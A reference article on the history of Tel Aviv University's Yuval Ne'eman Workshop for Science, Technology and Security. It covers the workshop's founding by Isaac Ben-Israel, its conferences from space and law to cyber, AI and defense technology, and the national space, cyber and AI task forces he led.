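# The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security at Tel Aviv University: Founding and History

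## How Isaac Ben-Israel founded the workshop and why it bears Yuval Ne'eman's name

The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security is a research and conference unit of Tel Aviv University. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general and a professor at the university, founded it in 2002 and still heads it. Its researchers write papers on national security policy, and at its conferences officers, officials, politicians, scientists and company executives speak to audiences that include the general public. The workshop's online archive, *Past Conferences*, lists 119 conferences between November 2002 and September 2026.

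"Workshop" here translates the Hebrew *sadna* and means a standing body with a head, a director and researchers, whereas in English the word usually means a meeting that lasts a day or two. The Hebrew term has at times covered single events too. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *האתגר הגרעיני במזרח התיכון* (2007), an invitation to a conference on the nuclear challenge in the Middle East, lists that academic year's six conferences under the heading "program of workshops".

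### From the air force to the university

Ben-Israel, who comes from Tel Aviv, joined the air force of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) after high school in 1967 and served continuously until 2002. These dates come from *Major General (Res.) Prof. Isaac Ben Israel*, a short biography on the website of the EMET Prize, an Israeli prize whose committee he joined in 2011. During his service he studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Tel Aviv University, and in 1988 he completed a doctorate in philosophy.

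Ben-Israel held military posts in both analysis and weapons development. According to Tel Aviv University's *Major Gen. (Ret.) Prof. Isaac Ben-Israel*, he headed the air force's operations research branch, which applies mathematical methods to military planning, and the analysis and assessment division of air force intelligence. As head of operations research, he helped plan the 1981 air strike on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor. From 1991 to 1997 he ran military research and development for the IDF and the defense ministry. In January 1998 he was promoted to major general and became head of MAFAT, the ministry's directorate for weapons research and development. He also published two books, *Dialogues on Science and Defense* in 1989 and *The Philosophy of Intelligence* in 1999.

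MAFAT connects the military with the companies and laboratories that can produce the equipment it needs. Yaakov Nagel, then the scientific deputy to MAFAT's head, explained how this worked for ground robots at a Yuval Ne'eman Workshop conference in December 2009. His talk appears in the workshop's conference report, *רובוטים, חיידקים ועוצמה* (2010). MAFAT had set up a special branch for ground robotics a few years earlier, and its research units were running a program with a five-year budget. The directorate was willing to buy existing vehicles, but it developed the subsystems independently and fitted them to the vehicles. One result, an unmanned border-patrol system, was by then operating in one sector in the south of the country and one in the north. Nagel thought that developers, field units and industry worked together well in Israel, largely because the IDF is short of people and many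 reservists do related work in civilian life.

At the same conference, Gal Kaminka, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, described software that lets a team of robots divide up a border patrol. If one robot stops to deal with a breach in the fence, the others cover its stretch. MAFAT and the Israel Academy of Sciences had supported the project. Both talks took place seven years after Ben-Israel left the directorate, but they suggest that its head deals with generals, engineers and professors, and depends on politicians for the budget.

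Ben-Israel retired from the IDF in 2002 (in June, according to the RSA Conference's *Professor Isaac Ben-Israel*) and joined Tel Aviv University as a professor the same year. The workshop held its first conference in November.

### The gap the workshop was meant to fill

According to the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *About* page, Ben-Israel launched it "with the intention of exploring the links between science, technology and security". The page also lists open dialogue with the general public as an aim. The 2010 conference report had already stated the first aim in nearly identical words. Both are the institution's own descriptions, written years after the launch.

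Ben-Israel explained his idea at the opening conference, but the archive gives only the title of his talk. In a foreword to the 2010 report, he wrote that modern technology affects how armies fight and creates both opportunities and new challenges on the battlefield. He wrote that the conference on robots and sensors was meant to point these out, look at where the technology was heading and discuss the dilemmas that followed. His description would also fit many of the other conferences.

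Ben-Israel explained his thinking more fully at a session of the Science Committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, held to honor the physicist Yuval Ne'eman on his eightieth birthday, which fell in May 2005. According to Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, Ben-Israel told the committee about a project he had worked on to define the IDF's strategy. While looking for earlier papers, he had found one signed by David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, and written by Ne'eman, then a lieutenant colonel in charge of military planning. Ne'eman called for a small and smart army that would rely on science and technology, and argued that this required the whole country to keep up its scientific and technological level. Ben-Israel said the principles had stayed the same over fifty years, though the technology and conditions had changed.

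If the paper was right, decisions about universities and industry are also decisions about defense, and the people who make them need to understand one another. Ben-Israel did not connect the paper with the workshop in the remarks that Hayadan reported, so the link is an inference, but the workshop's early programs support it. In June 2003 the workshop devoted a day to "Technologies and Government". An adviser in the prime minister's office spoke on science and policy decisions, and Ben-Israel, as a former head of MAFAT, joined a round table on relations between technology and decision makers.

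### The launch and the opening conference

According to the workshop's own account, Ben-Israel set it up with two bodies at Tel Aviv University, the Harold Hartog School of Policy and Government and the Security Studies Program, which offers graduate courses in the field. Later invitations, from 2007 and 2008, support this account, as they carry the names of both bodies along with that of the Faculty of Social Sciences.

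The opening conference took place on 26 November 2002. Its English title is "History, Policy and Challenges" in the archive and "Political History and Challenges" in a notice of the same name from Tel Aviv University's cyber research center. Both are probably translations of the same Hebrew title.

Zvi Ben-Zvi, who headed the Security Studies Program at the time, chaired the opening. Ben-Israel presented the idea of the workshop. Greetings came from the university's president, Itamar Rabinovich, from its rector, Shimon Yankelevich, and from Jacob Ziv, president of the Israel Academy of Sciences. Five sessions followed:

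- Dan Meridor, a government minister, had the first session to himself. His subject was the theory of security in an era of non-conventional weapons, a term that covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms.
- Martin van Creveld, a military historian at the Hebrew University, spoke on the future of war. Shmuel Gordon, a reserve colonel at the same university, followed with "The Wars of Knights".
- Ben-Israel lectured on computer warfare, and Baruch Raz of Tel Aviv University on the technologies of the future.
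- Lieutenant General Moshe Ya'alon, chief of the general staff and so the IDF's most senior officer, discussed the part of technology in force building, the long-term planning of the military's units and weapons.
- Shimon Peres, whom the archive lists as a minister, closed the day with a lecture on science in security policy from Ben-Gurion's time onward.

Academics chaired the sessions, among them the chemist Joshua Jortner, a former president of the Academy. The seven lecturers were two politicians, the serving chief of staff, two former officers who had moved to universities, and two other scholars. Ben-Israel had left the military five months earlier, and the chief of staff probably took part more because of Ben-Israel's standing in the defense establishment than because of the workshop's, which was still little known.

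The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop seems to have built its archive from printed programs, since two speakers in the entry for an August 2025 conference still have the note "subject to final approval" beside their names. The archive is therefore good evidence of whom Ben-Israel invited in 2002 and what they were due to talk about, but weaker evidence of who attended.

### Yuval Ne'eman

Ne'eman was a soldier, physicist, university president and politician, and for long periods he held more than one of these roles at once. He was born in Tel Aviv in 1925, finished high school at 15 and trained as an engineer. He fought as an infantry officer on the Egyptian front in the 1948 war. According to *Prof. Yuval Ne'eman* (2006), the physicist Haim Harari's obituary in Physics Today, he afterwards took charge of military planning and then became deputy head of military intelligence, with the rank of colonel.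 The paper that Ben-Israel found dates from Ne'eman's time in planning.

Ne'eman also had a part in Israel's nuclear history. In the early 1950s he disappeared from a large exercise of the reserve brigade he commanded, and his officers heard that he was in hospital with typhus. Brilliant (2006), in *Leading Physicist And Uncle Of Israeli Nuclear Bomb Dies*, reported for the news agency UPI that Ne'eman was actually in France, on a mission that eventually gave Israel its nuclear option. In the 1960s Ne'eman briefly directed a research institute of the Israel Atomic Energy Commission.

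Ne'eman's scientific reputation rests on work he began while serving as military attaché in London. By 1960 physicists knew of more than twenty hadrons, a class of particles then thought to be elementary that includes the proton and the neutron, but had no satisfactory way to classify them. Ne'eman, then a doctoral student at Imperial College, found one in a mathematical symmetry known as SU(3). The symmetry allows only families of certain sizes, including eight and ten, and the proton and the neutron fitted into a family of eight. A family of ten included a particle no one had seen, the omega-minus. Physicists accepted the classification when an American laboratory detected the particle in 1964 with the properties the scheme required. Murray Gell-Mann in California had independently arrived at the same scheme, which he called the "eightfold way". It led to the theory of quarks, the constituents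 of hadrons.

Back in Israel, Ne'eman created the physics department at the then-new Tel Aviv University, and in 1971 he became the university's president. He held the post until 1975 according to a *CERN Courier* obituary that the university reprints, or until 1977 according to other accounts. During the 1970s he also worked for the defense ministry, as a senior assistant to the minister and as chief scientist. Ben-Israel told the Knesset committee that he held the chief scientist's post himself many years later.

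Ne'eman entered party politics because he objected to the terms of Israel's 1979 peace agreement with Egypt, under which Israel gave up Sinai. He founded Tehiya ("revival"), a party to the right of the government, and sat in the Knesset from 1981 to 1990. He was minister of science from 1982 to 1984 and again from 1990 to 1992, when he also held the energy ministry. He was the first head of the Israel Space Agency, from 1983 until Ben-Israel succeeded him as chair in 2005.

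Ne'eman told the committee in 2005 that, despite holding these offices, he had not always been able to convince decision-makers. According to Hayadan's report, he gave the example of Yitzhak Rabin, twice prime minister. Ne'eman said Rabin recalled in his memoirs once being asked why Israel needed a satellite, and answering that it did not and that the idea must be some nonsense of Ne'eman's.

### When the workshop took his name, and why

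Ne'eman took part in the workshop almost from the start. On 24 December 2002, he lectured on trends in space research and chaired a session at its second conference, which was about space. The workshop did not yet bear his name. The publisher's description of *מהאדם בקרב עד החלל החיצון* (Modan, 2006), a book of lectures from the workshop's first period, refers to the "Tel Aviv Workshop for Science, Technology and Security" and does not mention Ne'eman.

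Ne'eman died on 26 April 2006. On 13 June the workshop held a conference on decision and victory in war, which opened with tributes to him from Jortner and Dani Leviatan, by then the university's rector. The archived program lists no naming ceremony.

The earliest known program bearing Ne'eman's name is the workshop's invitation for 22 November 2007, which is headed, in translation, "Tel Aviv Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, named for Prof. Yuval Ne'eman". The university therefore probably renamed the workshop between his death and that date. The start of that range is less certain than the end, because the publisher may have kept using an old name after the university changed it.

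For some years the workshop combined the two names. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Nation Empowerment and Space* (2008), an English invitation for February of that year, uses "The Yuval Neeman Tel Aviv Workshop". The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *עליונות ביטחונית* (2008), the invitation to a November conference on security superiority, still uses the double name in Hebrew. By August 2010 "Tel Aviv" no longer appeared on the title page of the conference report, but it remained in use online for longer. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *אבטחה עתידית* (2013), an invitation for that December, has the present name in its heading but directs readers to a Facebook page called the "Tel Aviv Workshop".

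Later texts use the workshop's present name even when describing its founding. The university's notice about the opening conference, held in November 2002, calls the workshop the "Yuval Ne'eman Workshop", although Ne'eman was still alive and the name was not yet in use. Ben-Israel's official biographies show the same change. In one version, he founded the "Tel-Aviv University Workshop" in 2002. Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Isaac Ben-Israel* has almost the same wording but includes posts he held as late as 2015, and it says he founded the "Yuval Ne'eman Workshop" in 2002.

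The reason for the name is less well documented than the date. The invitations of November 2007 and November 2008 use the name without explaining it. The workshop's *National Initiatives* comes closest to an explanation, describing the workshop as "dedicated to the distinguished Israeli physicist and statesman Yuval Ne'eman", but it doesn't say why this unit in particular was named after him. Ne'eman had been president of the university and had recently died, which would be reason enough. Ben-Israel also had reasons of his own. He had followed Ne'eman as chief scientist at the defense ministry and as chairman of the space agency. In 2005, a year before Ne'eman died, Ben-Israel had praised him before the Knesset committee for arguing half a century earlier for an army built on science.

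## How the conferences moved from defense technology to space, cyber and AI

The programs in the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's conference archive only partly support the impression that it began with defense technology and added space, cyber security and AI later. Ben-Israel lectured on computer warfare on the workshop's first day, and the second conference was about space. In its first three years the workshop held more conferences on law, ethics and the media than on weapons. The larger change came after 2010, when cyber security and then AI took up much of the program. Military subjects returned after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

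### What the archive covers

Of the 119 events in the archive, 56 took place by May 2010. The other 63 are spread over the following sixteen years, with none in 2011 or 2012. The workshop's annual cyber conferences must have begun in those two years, because the June 2013 conference is listed in its program as the third. The 2013 conference is also missing from the archive.

The main archive page links to separate sites for Cyber Week and AI Week, the university's largest conferences on cyber security and AI. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Events Archive* lists seven events from 2023 to 2025 that are missing from the main archive, including both weeks in 2024 and 2025. A count based on the main archive therefore undercounts cyber security and AI events in the later years.

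The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's archive of events has also grown. An earlier version listed 69 events and 658 speakers. The present one has 50 more events but only 45 more speakers (703 in total), because many of the added entries consist of just a date and a title.

Some of the added dates are doubtful. The workshop numbered its early conferences, so three should fall between No. 2, in December 2002, and No. 6, on 28 April 2003. The archive lists four, two of them on consecutive days in February. One date may be wrong, or the workshop may have counted the two days as one conference.

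"Conference" is also a loose term here, since the 119 include book launches, a lunch with a member of the British House of Lords and a gathering of air force veterans. Where the archive gives a program, it lists who was due to speak. The page's generation date is 16 August 2026, but it already names nine speakers for an event on 7 September.

### Space, robots and much else

The second conference, on 24 December 2002, was the workshop's first on space, according to a Tel Aviv University notice mistitled *Space Conference 2022*. Ben-Israel spoke on space and security, and Eitan Ben Eliyahu, a former air force commander, on satellites in the future battlefield. Joseph Joachim of Tel Aviv University presented an experiment for Israel's first astronaut, Ilan Ramon, who flew on the space shuttle Columbia the following month. Engineers from the defense companies El-Op and ELTA covered optical and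 radar photography from orbit. The day ended with a round table that included the head of the Israel Space Agency, a member of the Knesset and the chief executives of El-Op and the arms company Rafael.

Space then stayed on the program for almost two decades. The five speakers at a February 2008 event included the head of the Indian space agency and A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a former president of India. The archive lists 66 speakers for the January 2018 conference in the series named after Ramon, more than for any other event. They included the heads of the European, French and Italian space agencies. No event in the archive has had "space" in its title since a meeting with an American astronaut in January 2020.

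Robotics was also an early topic. On 13 December 2005, project managers from Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael presented the Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, and the Protector, an unmanned naval weapon system. An officer from MAFAT spoke about drones. Scientists discussed mechanical substitutes for human abilities, interfaces between nerves and machines, and what engineers could learn from how an octopus moves. Ben-Israel closed the day with a lecture on robotics and the future battlefield.

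Around these conferences the workshop covered subjects with little or no engineering in them. In the first half of 2004 alone, it held conferences on the legal, economic and media aspects of security, on the life sciences and on ethics:

- At the legal conference, the commander of the air force spoke about dilemmas in the use of force, and a journalist about the public's right to know.
- The life sciences program had a session on animals in security work. One of its talks was about how birds and air force planes could share the sky.
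- The last session on ethics gave two philosophers' views of "refusal", presumably the refusal to do military service.

A June 2003 conference on nuclear energy covered fusion, reactors for space travel, arms control and public health. The May 2005 conference was about education. Its speakers included Eviatar Matania of MAFAT, who later headed the National Cyber Bureau, the prime minister's cyber policy office.

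The May 2007 conference "Iran, the Jews and the Bomb" opened with the Islamic Republic's hostility to Jews and Holocaust denial, then covered Iran's relations with the Arab world, and turned to nuclear weapons only in its last session. In that session, Ben-Israel presented a case study of the Iraqi reactor, whose bombing he had helped to plan.

Conferences on particular weapons and branches of the military were most frequent a few years after the workshop was founded. Between March 2006 and December 2007 it held seven, on air power, military communications, the navy, ground battle, ballistic missiles and rockets, "the missile war", and electro-optics, the technology behind military cameras and lasers. Hezbollah's rocket fire on Israel during the war in the summer of 2006 probably explains some of this interest, but three of the seven took place before the war. Any defense technology period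 came after the conferences on space, law and ethics.

### From information warfare to Cyber Week

Before 2010, computer attack and defense came up mostly in single talks at conferences on other subjects. Ben-Israel lectured on computer warfare in 2002 and spoke on the norms of information warfare at the legal conference in January 2004. Three months later, a lecturer from the University of Haifa discussed cyber terror at the media conference. The workshop devoted a day in February 2003 to "Information, Communications and Computing", but the archive has no program for it.

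"Information Warfare", on 13 April 2010, is the first event in the archive with a full program on the subject. Its three sessions dealt with dilemmas, threats and responses. Deborah Housen-Couriel, a lawyer, asked why information warfare needed international law. A researcher from the security company McAfee drew lessons from Operation Aurora, a series of intrusions into Google and other American companies that Google had disclosed three months earlier. Other speakers covered networks of hijacked computers, encryption, and how an attacker would see a country's critical infrastructure. Boaz Dolev, who had run the government's online services, spoke about setting up a cyber defense for the government. Six of the eleven speakers came from companies, and none was a serving officer.

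The next surviving program is for the third annual international cyber security conference of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop (2013) and the National Cyber Bureau, on 12 June 2013. The conference was free and open to the public. Matania and Shimon Peres, by then Israel's president, spoke in the opening session. Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, lectured on cyber war and peace, and Thomas Rid of King's College London lectured on the attribution problem, the difficulty of finding out who is behind an attack. A session called "Hacking the Human Brain" had talks on neuroscience and on emulating a brain in a computer.

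At a workshop conference on robotics, also missing from the archive, Ben-Israel said that cyber would "probably be Israel's main focus for the next few years". The Israeli homeland security site iHLS quoted him in an undated report, *Yuval Ne'eman Workshop*. The conference probably took place in 2014, since Yaakov Perry, who opened it, was science minister at the time and the university had opened its cyber research center that week.

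The fourth annual cyber conference began on 14 September 2014 and lasted two days. The archive entry lists no co-organizer, but Matania, whose bureau organized the 2013 conference with the workshop, spoke at the end of the first day. About half of the 53 speakers listed in the program were from companies.

On the first day Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, and Nadav Zafrir, a former head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, shared a session on "the frontline of cybersecurity". The sessions that followed were mostly commercial. Gil Shwed, the founder of the security company Check Point, spoke on innovation, investors and founders explained how start-ups succeed, and executives from Intel and Qualcomm discussed the internet of things (everyday devices connected to the internet). Between the sessions on innovation and start-ups, three academics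 spoke on hacking the brain. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu gave the closing address.

The second day focused more on governments. Officials from the US State Department, the British Cabinet Office and NATO compared national strategies. Speakers from Elbit, Lockheed Martin and Israel Aerospace Industries gave the defense industry's view in one session, and the finance minister, Yair Lapid, took part in another on threats to banks. Eugene Kaspersky, head of the Russian antivirus company named after him, spoke on new threats. The minister of defense, Moshe Ya'alon, closed the event. He had also spoken at the workshop's opening conference, when he was chief of the general staff.

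The workshop's intended audience had changed since 2002. In its first year it had brought together Israeli officers, scholars and arms makers to discuss Israel's own security. The cyber conference also let Israeli companies meet foreign officials and customers. In June 2016 the speakers included the US deputy secretary of homeland security and the director general of China's cyber security bureau. From April 2015 the workshop also ran a series of meetings for ambassadors, several of them about cyber security.

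By February 2017 the yearly event had become Cyber Week. The name first appears in the archive in the program of that month's ambassadors' meeting, which describes Ben-Israel as chairman of Cyber Week 2017. The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (Blavatnik ICRC), which Ben-Israel also heads, runs the event jointly with the workshop, the university, the National Cyber Directorate and the foreign ministry, according to the center's *Cyber Week*.

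### The 2016 AI conference and AI Week

The first event in the archive with AI in its title is "Artificial Intelligence: Implications and Solutions", held on 22 March 2016. Its program has twelve speakers. The university's rector, the dean of social sciences and workshop director Gili Drob-Heistein gave greetings, and the other nine gave talks.

Much of the day was about brains and robots. Ben-Israel opened with the boundary between natural and artificial intelligence. Matti Mintz, a psychologist, spoke about copying from the brain into machines. Hamutal Meridor of the data analysis company Palantir discussed the brain as the interface of the future, and Nathan Intrator of Tel Aviv University covered links between brains and computers. Gal Kaminka discussed very small robots and the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws for robot behavior. Goren Gordon spoke about robots with curiosity, and Sarit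 Kraus about systems that support teams of people and robots.

The two remaining talks were closer to what people now usually mean by AI. Lior Wolf of Tel Aviv University lectured on "the deep learning revolution", the spread of programs that learn from large amounts of data through many layers of simple units. Ofer Lavi of IBM described how such systems would affect people's professions. No title in the program mentions weapons or security.

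Several of the speakers had already taken part in workshop events on other subjects. Kaminka and Kraus had spoken at the robotics conference of December 2009, and Wolf and Intrator had appeared in a session on the brain and machine learning at the 2015 cyber conference. In February 2014 the workshop had held a conference on the human brain, where the physicist Eshel Ben-Jacob spoke on man's advantage over the computer and Ben-Israel on the computer's advantage over man. The workshop's coverage of AI therefore grew out of the robotics and brain research it had covered for years, and the cyber conferences gave AI a large audience.

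The archive lists AI Week under 1 February 2019. The day may only stand for the month, since it was a Friday, when Israel's weekend begins, and the entry has no program. Three other events that year had AI in their titles: an ambassadors' meeting on artificial and human intelligence, a closed session for Israeli and Italian researchers, and a joint conference for AI and cyber researchers, with speakers from the chip companies Mellanox and Nvidia.

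### A count of titles in five years

A tally compiled for this reference of every event title in 2003, 2009, 2016, 2019 and 2025 shows the shift more precisely. Each event counts in only one category. If a title has two themes, the first determines the category, so "Between Space and Nuclear" (2009) counts as a space event.

| Theme of the title | 2003 | 2009 | 2016 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
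| Military affairs and strategy | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Space | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Computing and cyber | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| AI and robotics | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Other science, law and society | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No clear subject in the title | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All events | 8 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 6 |

In 2003 the largest group of events covered other science, law and society, with the titles "Law", "Biology and Medicine", "Future Technologies", "Nuclear Energy" and "Technologies and Government". Only two titles were military, "Missiles and Guided Weapons" and "New Security Paradigm". Computing, cyber, AI and robotics together made up one event in eight in 2003 and one in six in 2009, then rose to three in five in 2016 and seven in ten in 2019.

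Some of these classifications are debatable. A 2016 summit on digital health and cyber security is classed as "other science" because health comes first in its title. The two military events of 2025 are a conference on the war with Iran and the gathering of air force veterans, which was probably social.

The low figures for 2025 also reflect gaps in the archive. Adding the three events from that year on the workshop's second list brings the total to nine, of which three are military, three are on cyber or computing and one is on AI. Each year's sample is also small, so one event more or less changes the proportions considerably. The rise between 2009 and 2019 is too large to be explained by these problems, but the drop in 2025 may not be.

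### War, influence campaigns and DefenseTech Week

In the spring of 2024, during the war in Gaza, the workshop returned to subjects from its first decade. On 2 April it held a conference on how intelligence services reach their assessments. The program included a former director of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and five men it lists as former heads of military intelligence. One of them, Ya'alon, compared the failure to foresee the 1973 war with the failure of October 2023. A conference on air defense in May included talks on the early disputes between the defense ministry and the IDF over whether to build it. On 10 August 2025, officers, former intelligence chiefs and executives of the three largest Israeli arms companies were due to discuss Israel's twelve-day war with Iran that June.

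The workshop also continued to hold events on cyber and AI, which increasingly dealt with influence campaigns, or attempts to sway a population through false or coordinated messages. It had held seminars on cyber and elections in 2017 and 2019. A conference in March 2024 covered deepfakes (convincing fabricated video or sound), the detection of coordinated accounts, and AI in the Gaza war.

Two meetings in 2026 were about practical defenses. One, a round table on 29 April, brought together former security officials, AI researchers and specialists in online platforms to plan against antisemitic campaigns that use AI. Its program covered mapping threats, monitoring and disrupting campaigns in real time, and preparing to set up a permanent working group.

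On 25 May, in an Israeli election year, academics worked through three scenarios. In the first, tens of thousands of invented people and automated accounts make a message appear popular. In the second, deepfakes are meant to lower turnout and trust in institutions. In the third, a campaign uses leaked data to send each voter a different message. The meeting's recommendations to the Central Elections Committee included briefings by AI experts and fixed procedures for a rapid response.

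Cyber Week and AI Week now share a week, and in 2025 and 2026 the organizers moved both from June to the end of the year. *Cyber and AI week 2025* (2025), a notice on an Israeli embassy site, gave 23 June as the start date of the 2025 edition. Israel was still at war with Iran on that date, which is probably why Cyber Week took place on 8–11 December instead, with AI Week on its last two days. *Israel Cyber Week and AI Week 2026* (2025), an invitation to an official delegation, gave 22–25 June as the dates of the next edition. By October 2026, IsraelValley's *Cyber Week & AI Week* (2026) gave the dates as 9–12 November.

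They took place that November. Around 150 representatives of foreign companies, investment funds and state bodies came in delegations from 15 countries, according to the Russian-language news site NEWSru.co.il (2026). The organizers' page lists more than 11,000 attendees from over 100 countries, but gives no year. The figures don't contradict each other, since people can attend without a delegation, but the larger ones may well describe an earlier edition. Kempinski (2026), in *לא רק נשק גרעיני*, reported from the conference that Yossi Karadi, head of the National Cyber Directorate, had warned that Iran was using AI to develop its ability to attack computer networks.

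The first DefenseTech Week took place on 1–2 December 2025. At the opening of the second, on 2 December 2026, Amir Baram, director general of the defense ministry, outlined plans to invest in space and autonomous systems, Israel National News reported in *Defense chief* (2026). The two days also covered military AI, missile defense, cyber security and weapons manufacturing, according to *Estamos decididos a protegernos* (2026), a report in the Argentine defense magazine DEF. The workshop had held separate conferences on space, cyber security and AI, but here they appeared as branches of defense technology.

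In *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts — without reckoning with its complicity*, published in +972 Magazine, Peli (2026) argued that the university promotes, through conferences like this one, an industry whose products Israel uses against Palestinians. President Isaac Herzog defended that industry in his speech at the event, saying that Israel develops weapons because it values life and is determined to protect it. Peli names the organizers as the university, the defense ministry with MAFAT, the Blavatnik ICRC and the workshop. The speakers included Ben-Israel and Daniel Gold, who had spoken about defense against rockets at the workshop in April 2007 and now held Ben-Israel's old post as head of MAFAT.

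## National task forces on space, cyber security and AI

Between 2009 and 2020, Ben-Israel led three task forces that wrote national plans for Israel's leaders, first on space, then on cyber security and finally on AI. The cyber plan led within months to a new office under the prime minister. The government carried out only part of the space plan. It never discussed the AI plan, but in 2025 it set up an office much like the one proposed in the plan. The Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *National Initiatives* page lists all three task forces among the Workshop's efforts to bring science into national policy.

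### Space

President Shimon Peres and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu initiated the space task force in 2009, according to the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop. One of its main goals was to strengthen Israel's space industry. Ben-Israel led it with Menachem Greenbloom, the director of the science ministry. The government received the task force's recommendations in June 2010.

*Space As A National Project* (Paikowsky and Levi, 2010) set out the task force's plan for a self-sustaining industry. The science ministry published the report, but Deganit Paikowsky was the workshop's academic director and Ram Levi was one of its researchers, according to the staff list in a booklet on space from the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop (2010).

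The task force argued that Israel could and should win 3 to 5 percent of the world space market, a share worth $6–10 billion. Israeli space companies had sales of about $800 million in 2009, so reaching even the lower figure would require sales to grow more than sevenfold.

UPI's *Israel to launch civlian space program* (2010) put the planned investment at $77.5 million over five years, but two months later Van Der Meer (2010) reported $80 million a year for five years. The figures are so close that one report probably confused a yearly amount with a five-year total.

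The workshop dates the new national program to 2012. Around January of that year, Hayadan reported from the Ilan Ramon memorial conference that Menachem Kidron, the Space Agency's incoming chief executive, hoped to keep Israeli space engineers in the country and raise exports to billions of dollars a year. Ben-Israel, the agency's chairman, thought sales could reach $3 billion. That is half the lower end of the range in the 2010 report, though he may have meant an earlier date.

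An audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2023) found that, about 14 years after a crisis in the space sector in 2008, the government still had no national policy for civilian and military space and no funded multi-year plan. Three committees, presumably including Ben-Israel's, had made recommendations on space between 2010 and 2016, and the government had carried them out partly or not at all. It did raise the Space Agency's budget for civilian work. A Knesset subcommittee released only parts of the audit, for security reasons, so the full findings on military space are not public.

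Officials continued drafting plans after 2012. The Samuel Neaman Institute's *Promoting a Strategy for Commercial Space in Israel* describes a subcommittee that submitted its own report on commercial space at the end of 2014. The subcommittee's task was again to prepare for a long-term program.

*Can Israel Go Civil*, from the Jackson School of International Studies, points out that Ben-Israel headed Tel Aviv University's leading program in the field and also chaired the agency that supervised all civilian space activity. He was in effect advising the government on how much to support his own agency's work. But according to Hayadan, the National Council for Research and Development, a state advisory body, also separately recommended supporting a space program, which it called vital for Israel.

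### Cyber security

In 1999, before the workshop was founded and while he was still head of MAFAT, Ben-Israel wrote to the prime minister urging investment in cyber security, according to The Jerusalem Post. In December 2002, two weeks after the workshop's opening conference and before Ben-Israel led a task force, a ministerial committee adopted Resolution 84/B on protecting essential computer systems. The resolution made a steering committee in the National Security Council and a unit of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, responsible for the work.

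Netanyahu set up the National Cyber Initiative in 2010, with Ben-Israel as its head and Levi as coordinator. Hayadan reported that one subcommittee concluded that the 2002 arrangements no longer suited 2011 conditions and that the state lacked a broad national view of the problem. Another asked for central management of the country's cyber effort and more open rules on export permits.

The task force's main recommendation was a national cyber headquarters that would report directly to the prime minister and have a budget of 100 million shekels. According to Globes' *Israel vulnerable to cyber attack on civilian targets* (2011), it also wanted an office for infrastructure and the civilian sector, regulatory changes to encourage the cyber industry, and centers of excellence for research.

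The cover of the May 2011 report lists the science ministry and the National Council for Research and Development, which Ben-Israel chaired. The ministry holds the copyright. Levi edited the text, and according to a note inside, its writers cooperated with the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop. The surviving version is a third draft, marked for official use only.

On 7 August 2011, the government adopted Resolution 3611, which created the National Cyber Bureau in the Prime Minister's Office. The Government of Israel's *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (2011), an unofficial English translation, gives these terms:

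- The Bureau advises the prime minister and the government, recommends national cyber policy and promotes its implementation. On foreign affairs and security, its advice goes through the National Security Council.
- Each year it defines the threat that the country should prepare for. It also runs exercises, issues public warnings, and encourages research and the cyber industry.
- The prime minister appoints its head for three years, with the option of three more. The head answers directly to the prime minister, who was to review this arrangement within two years.
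- The resolution does not apply to the IDF, the police, the Shin Bet, the Mossad or the defense establishment. The Bureau had to agree separate arrangements with them.
- If no agency is clearly responsible for an area, or too many are, the Bureau can decide which one is. An agency that objects can take the dispute to the prime minister.
- The Bureau could spend up to 4.5 million shekels in 2011.

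The spending limit was far below the 100 million shekels in the recommendations, but it covered only the last months of the year. The prime minister had two months to propose a budget for the whole resolution.

The text shows Ben-Israel's influence. It instructs the Bureau's head to submit a work plan within 90 days, based on principles that Ben-Israel had outlined. It identifies him as chairman of the National Council for Research and Development but does not mention the workshop or Tel Aviv University. The first item for the work plan was to ask the higher education authorities to consider an academic center for cyber research. With the Bureau's help, several universities later opened such centers, including the Blavatnik ICRC at Tel Aviv.

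Matania, who appears among the researchers on the workshop's 2010 staff list, became the first head of the Bureau in January 2012. In 2015 the Government of Israel combined the Bureau with a new operational authority to form the National Cyber Directorate and put the Bureau's head in charge of both. The workshop's *About* page attributes the Directorate to the 2010 task force, but the government responded to the task force by creating the Bureau, and formed the Directorate through a separate decision four years later.

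### The AI initiative

In May 2018, on Netanyahu's instructions, the National Security Council appointed Ben-Israel and Matania to lead a national plan on AI and related technologies, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Matania had left the Cyber Directorate a few months earlier. Their goal was to make Israel one of the world's top five countries in the field within five years.

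Ben-Israel wrote in I-AML's *Artificial Intelligence is the Key to Economic Recovery* that work began in June 2018 and about 300 experts volunteered. According to Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled*, they came from the government, the IDF, universities and technology companies and sat on 15 subcommittees, although the comptroller counts 14 teams. The leaders gave Netanyahu a draft in the spring of 2019 and presented parts of it at AI Week. They delivered the final draft to the National Security Council that December, but the report became public only in September 2020.

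Ben-Israel and Matania asked the government to treat AI as critical infrastructure and to spend 10 billion shekels on it over five years. The money would pay for powerful computers, a local cloud service, quantum computing, university posts, school lessons and projects in fields such as health and farming. They also wanted an AI directorate in the Prime Minister's Office to manage the budget and coordinate the ministries, and they advised the government to think hard before spending more on AI without one.

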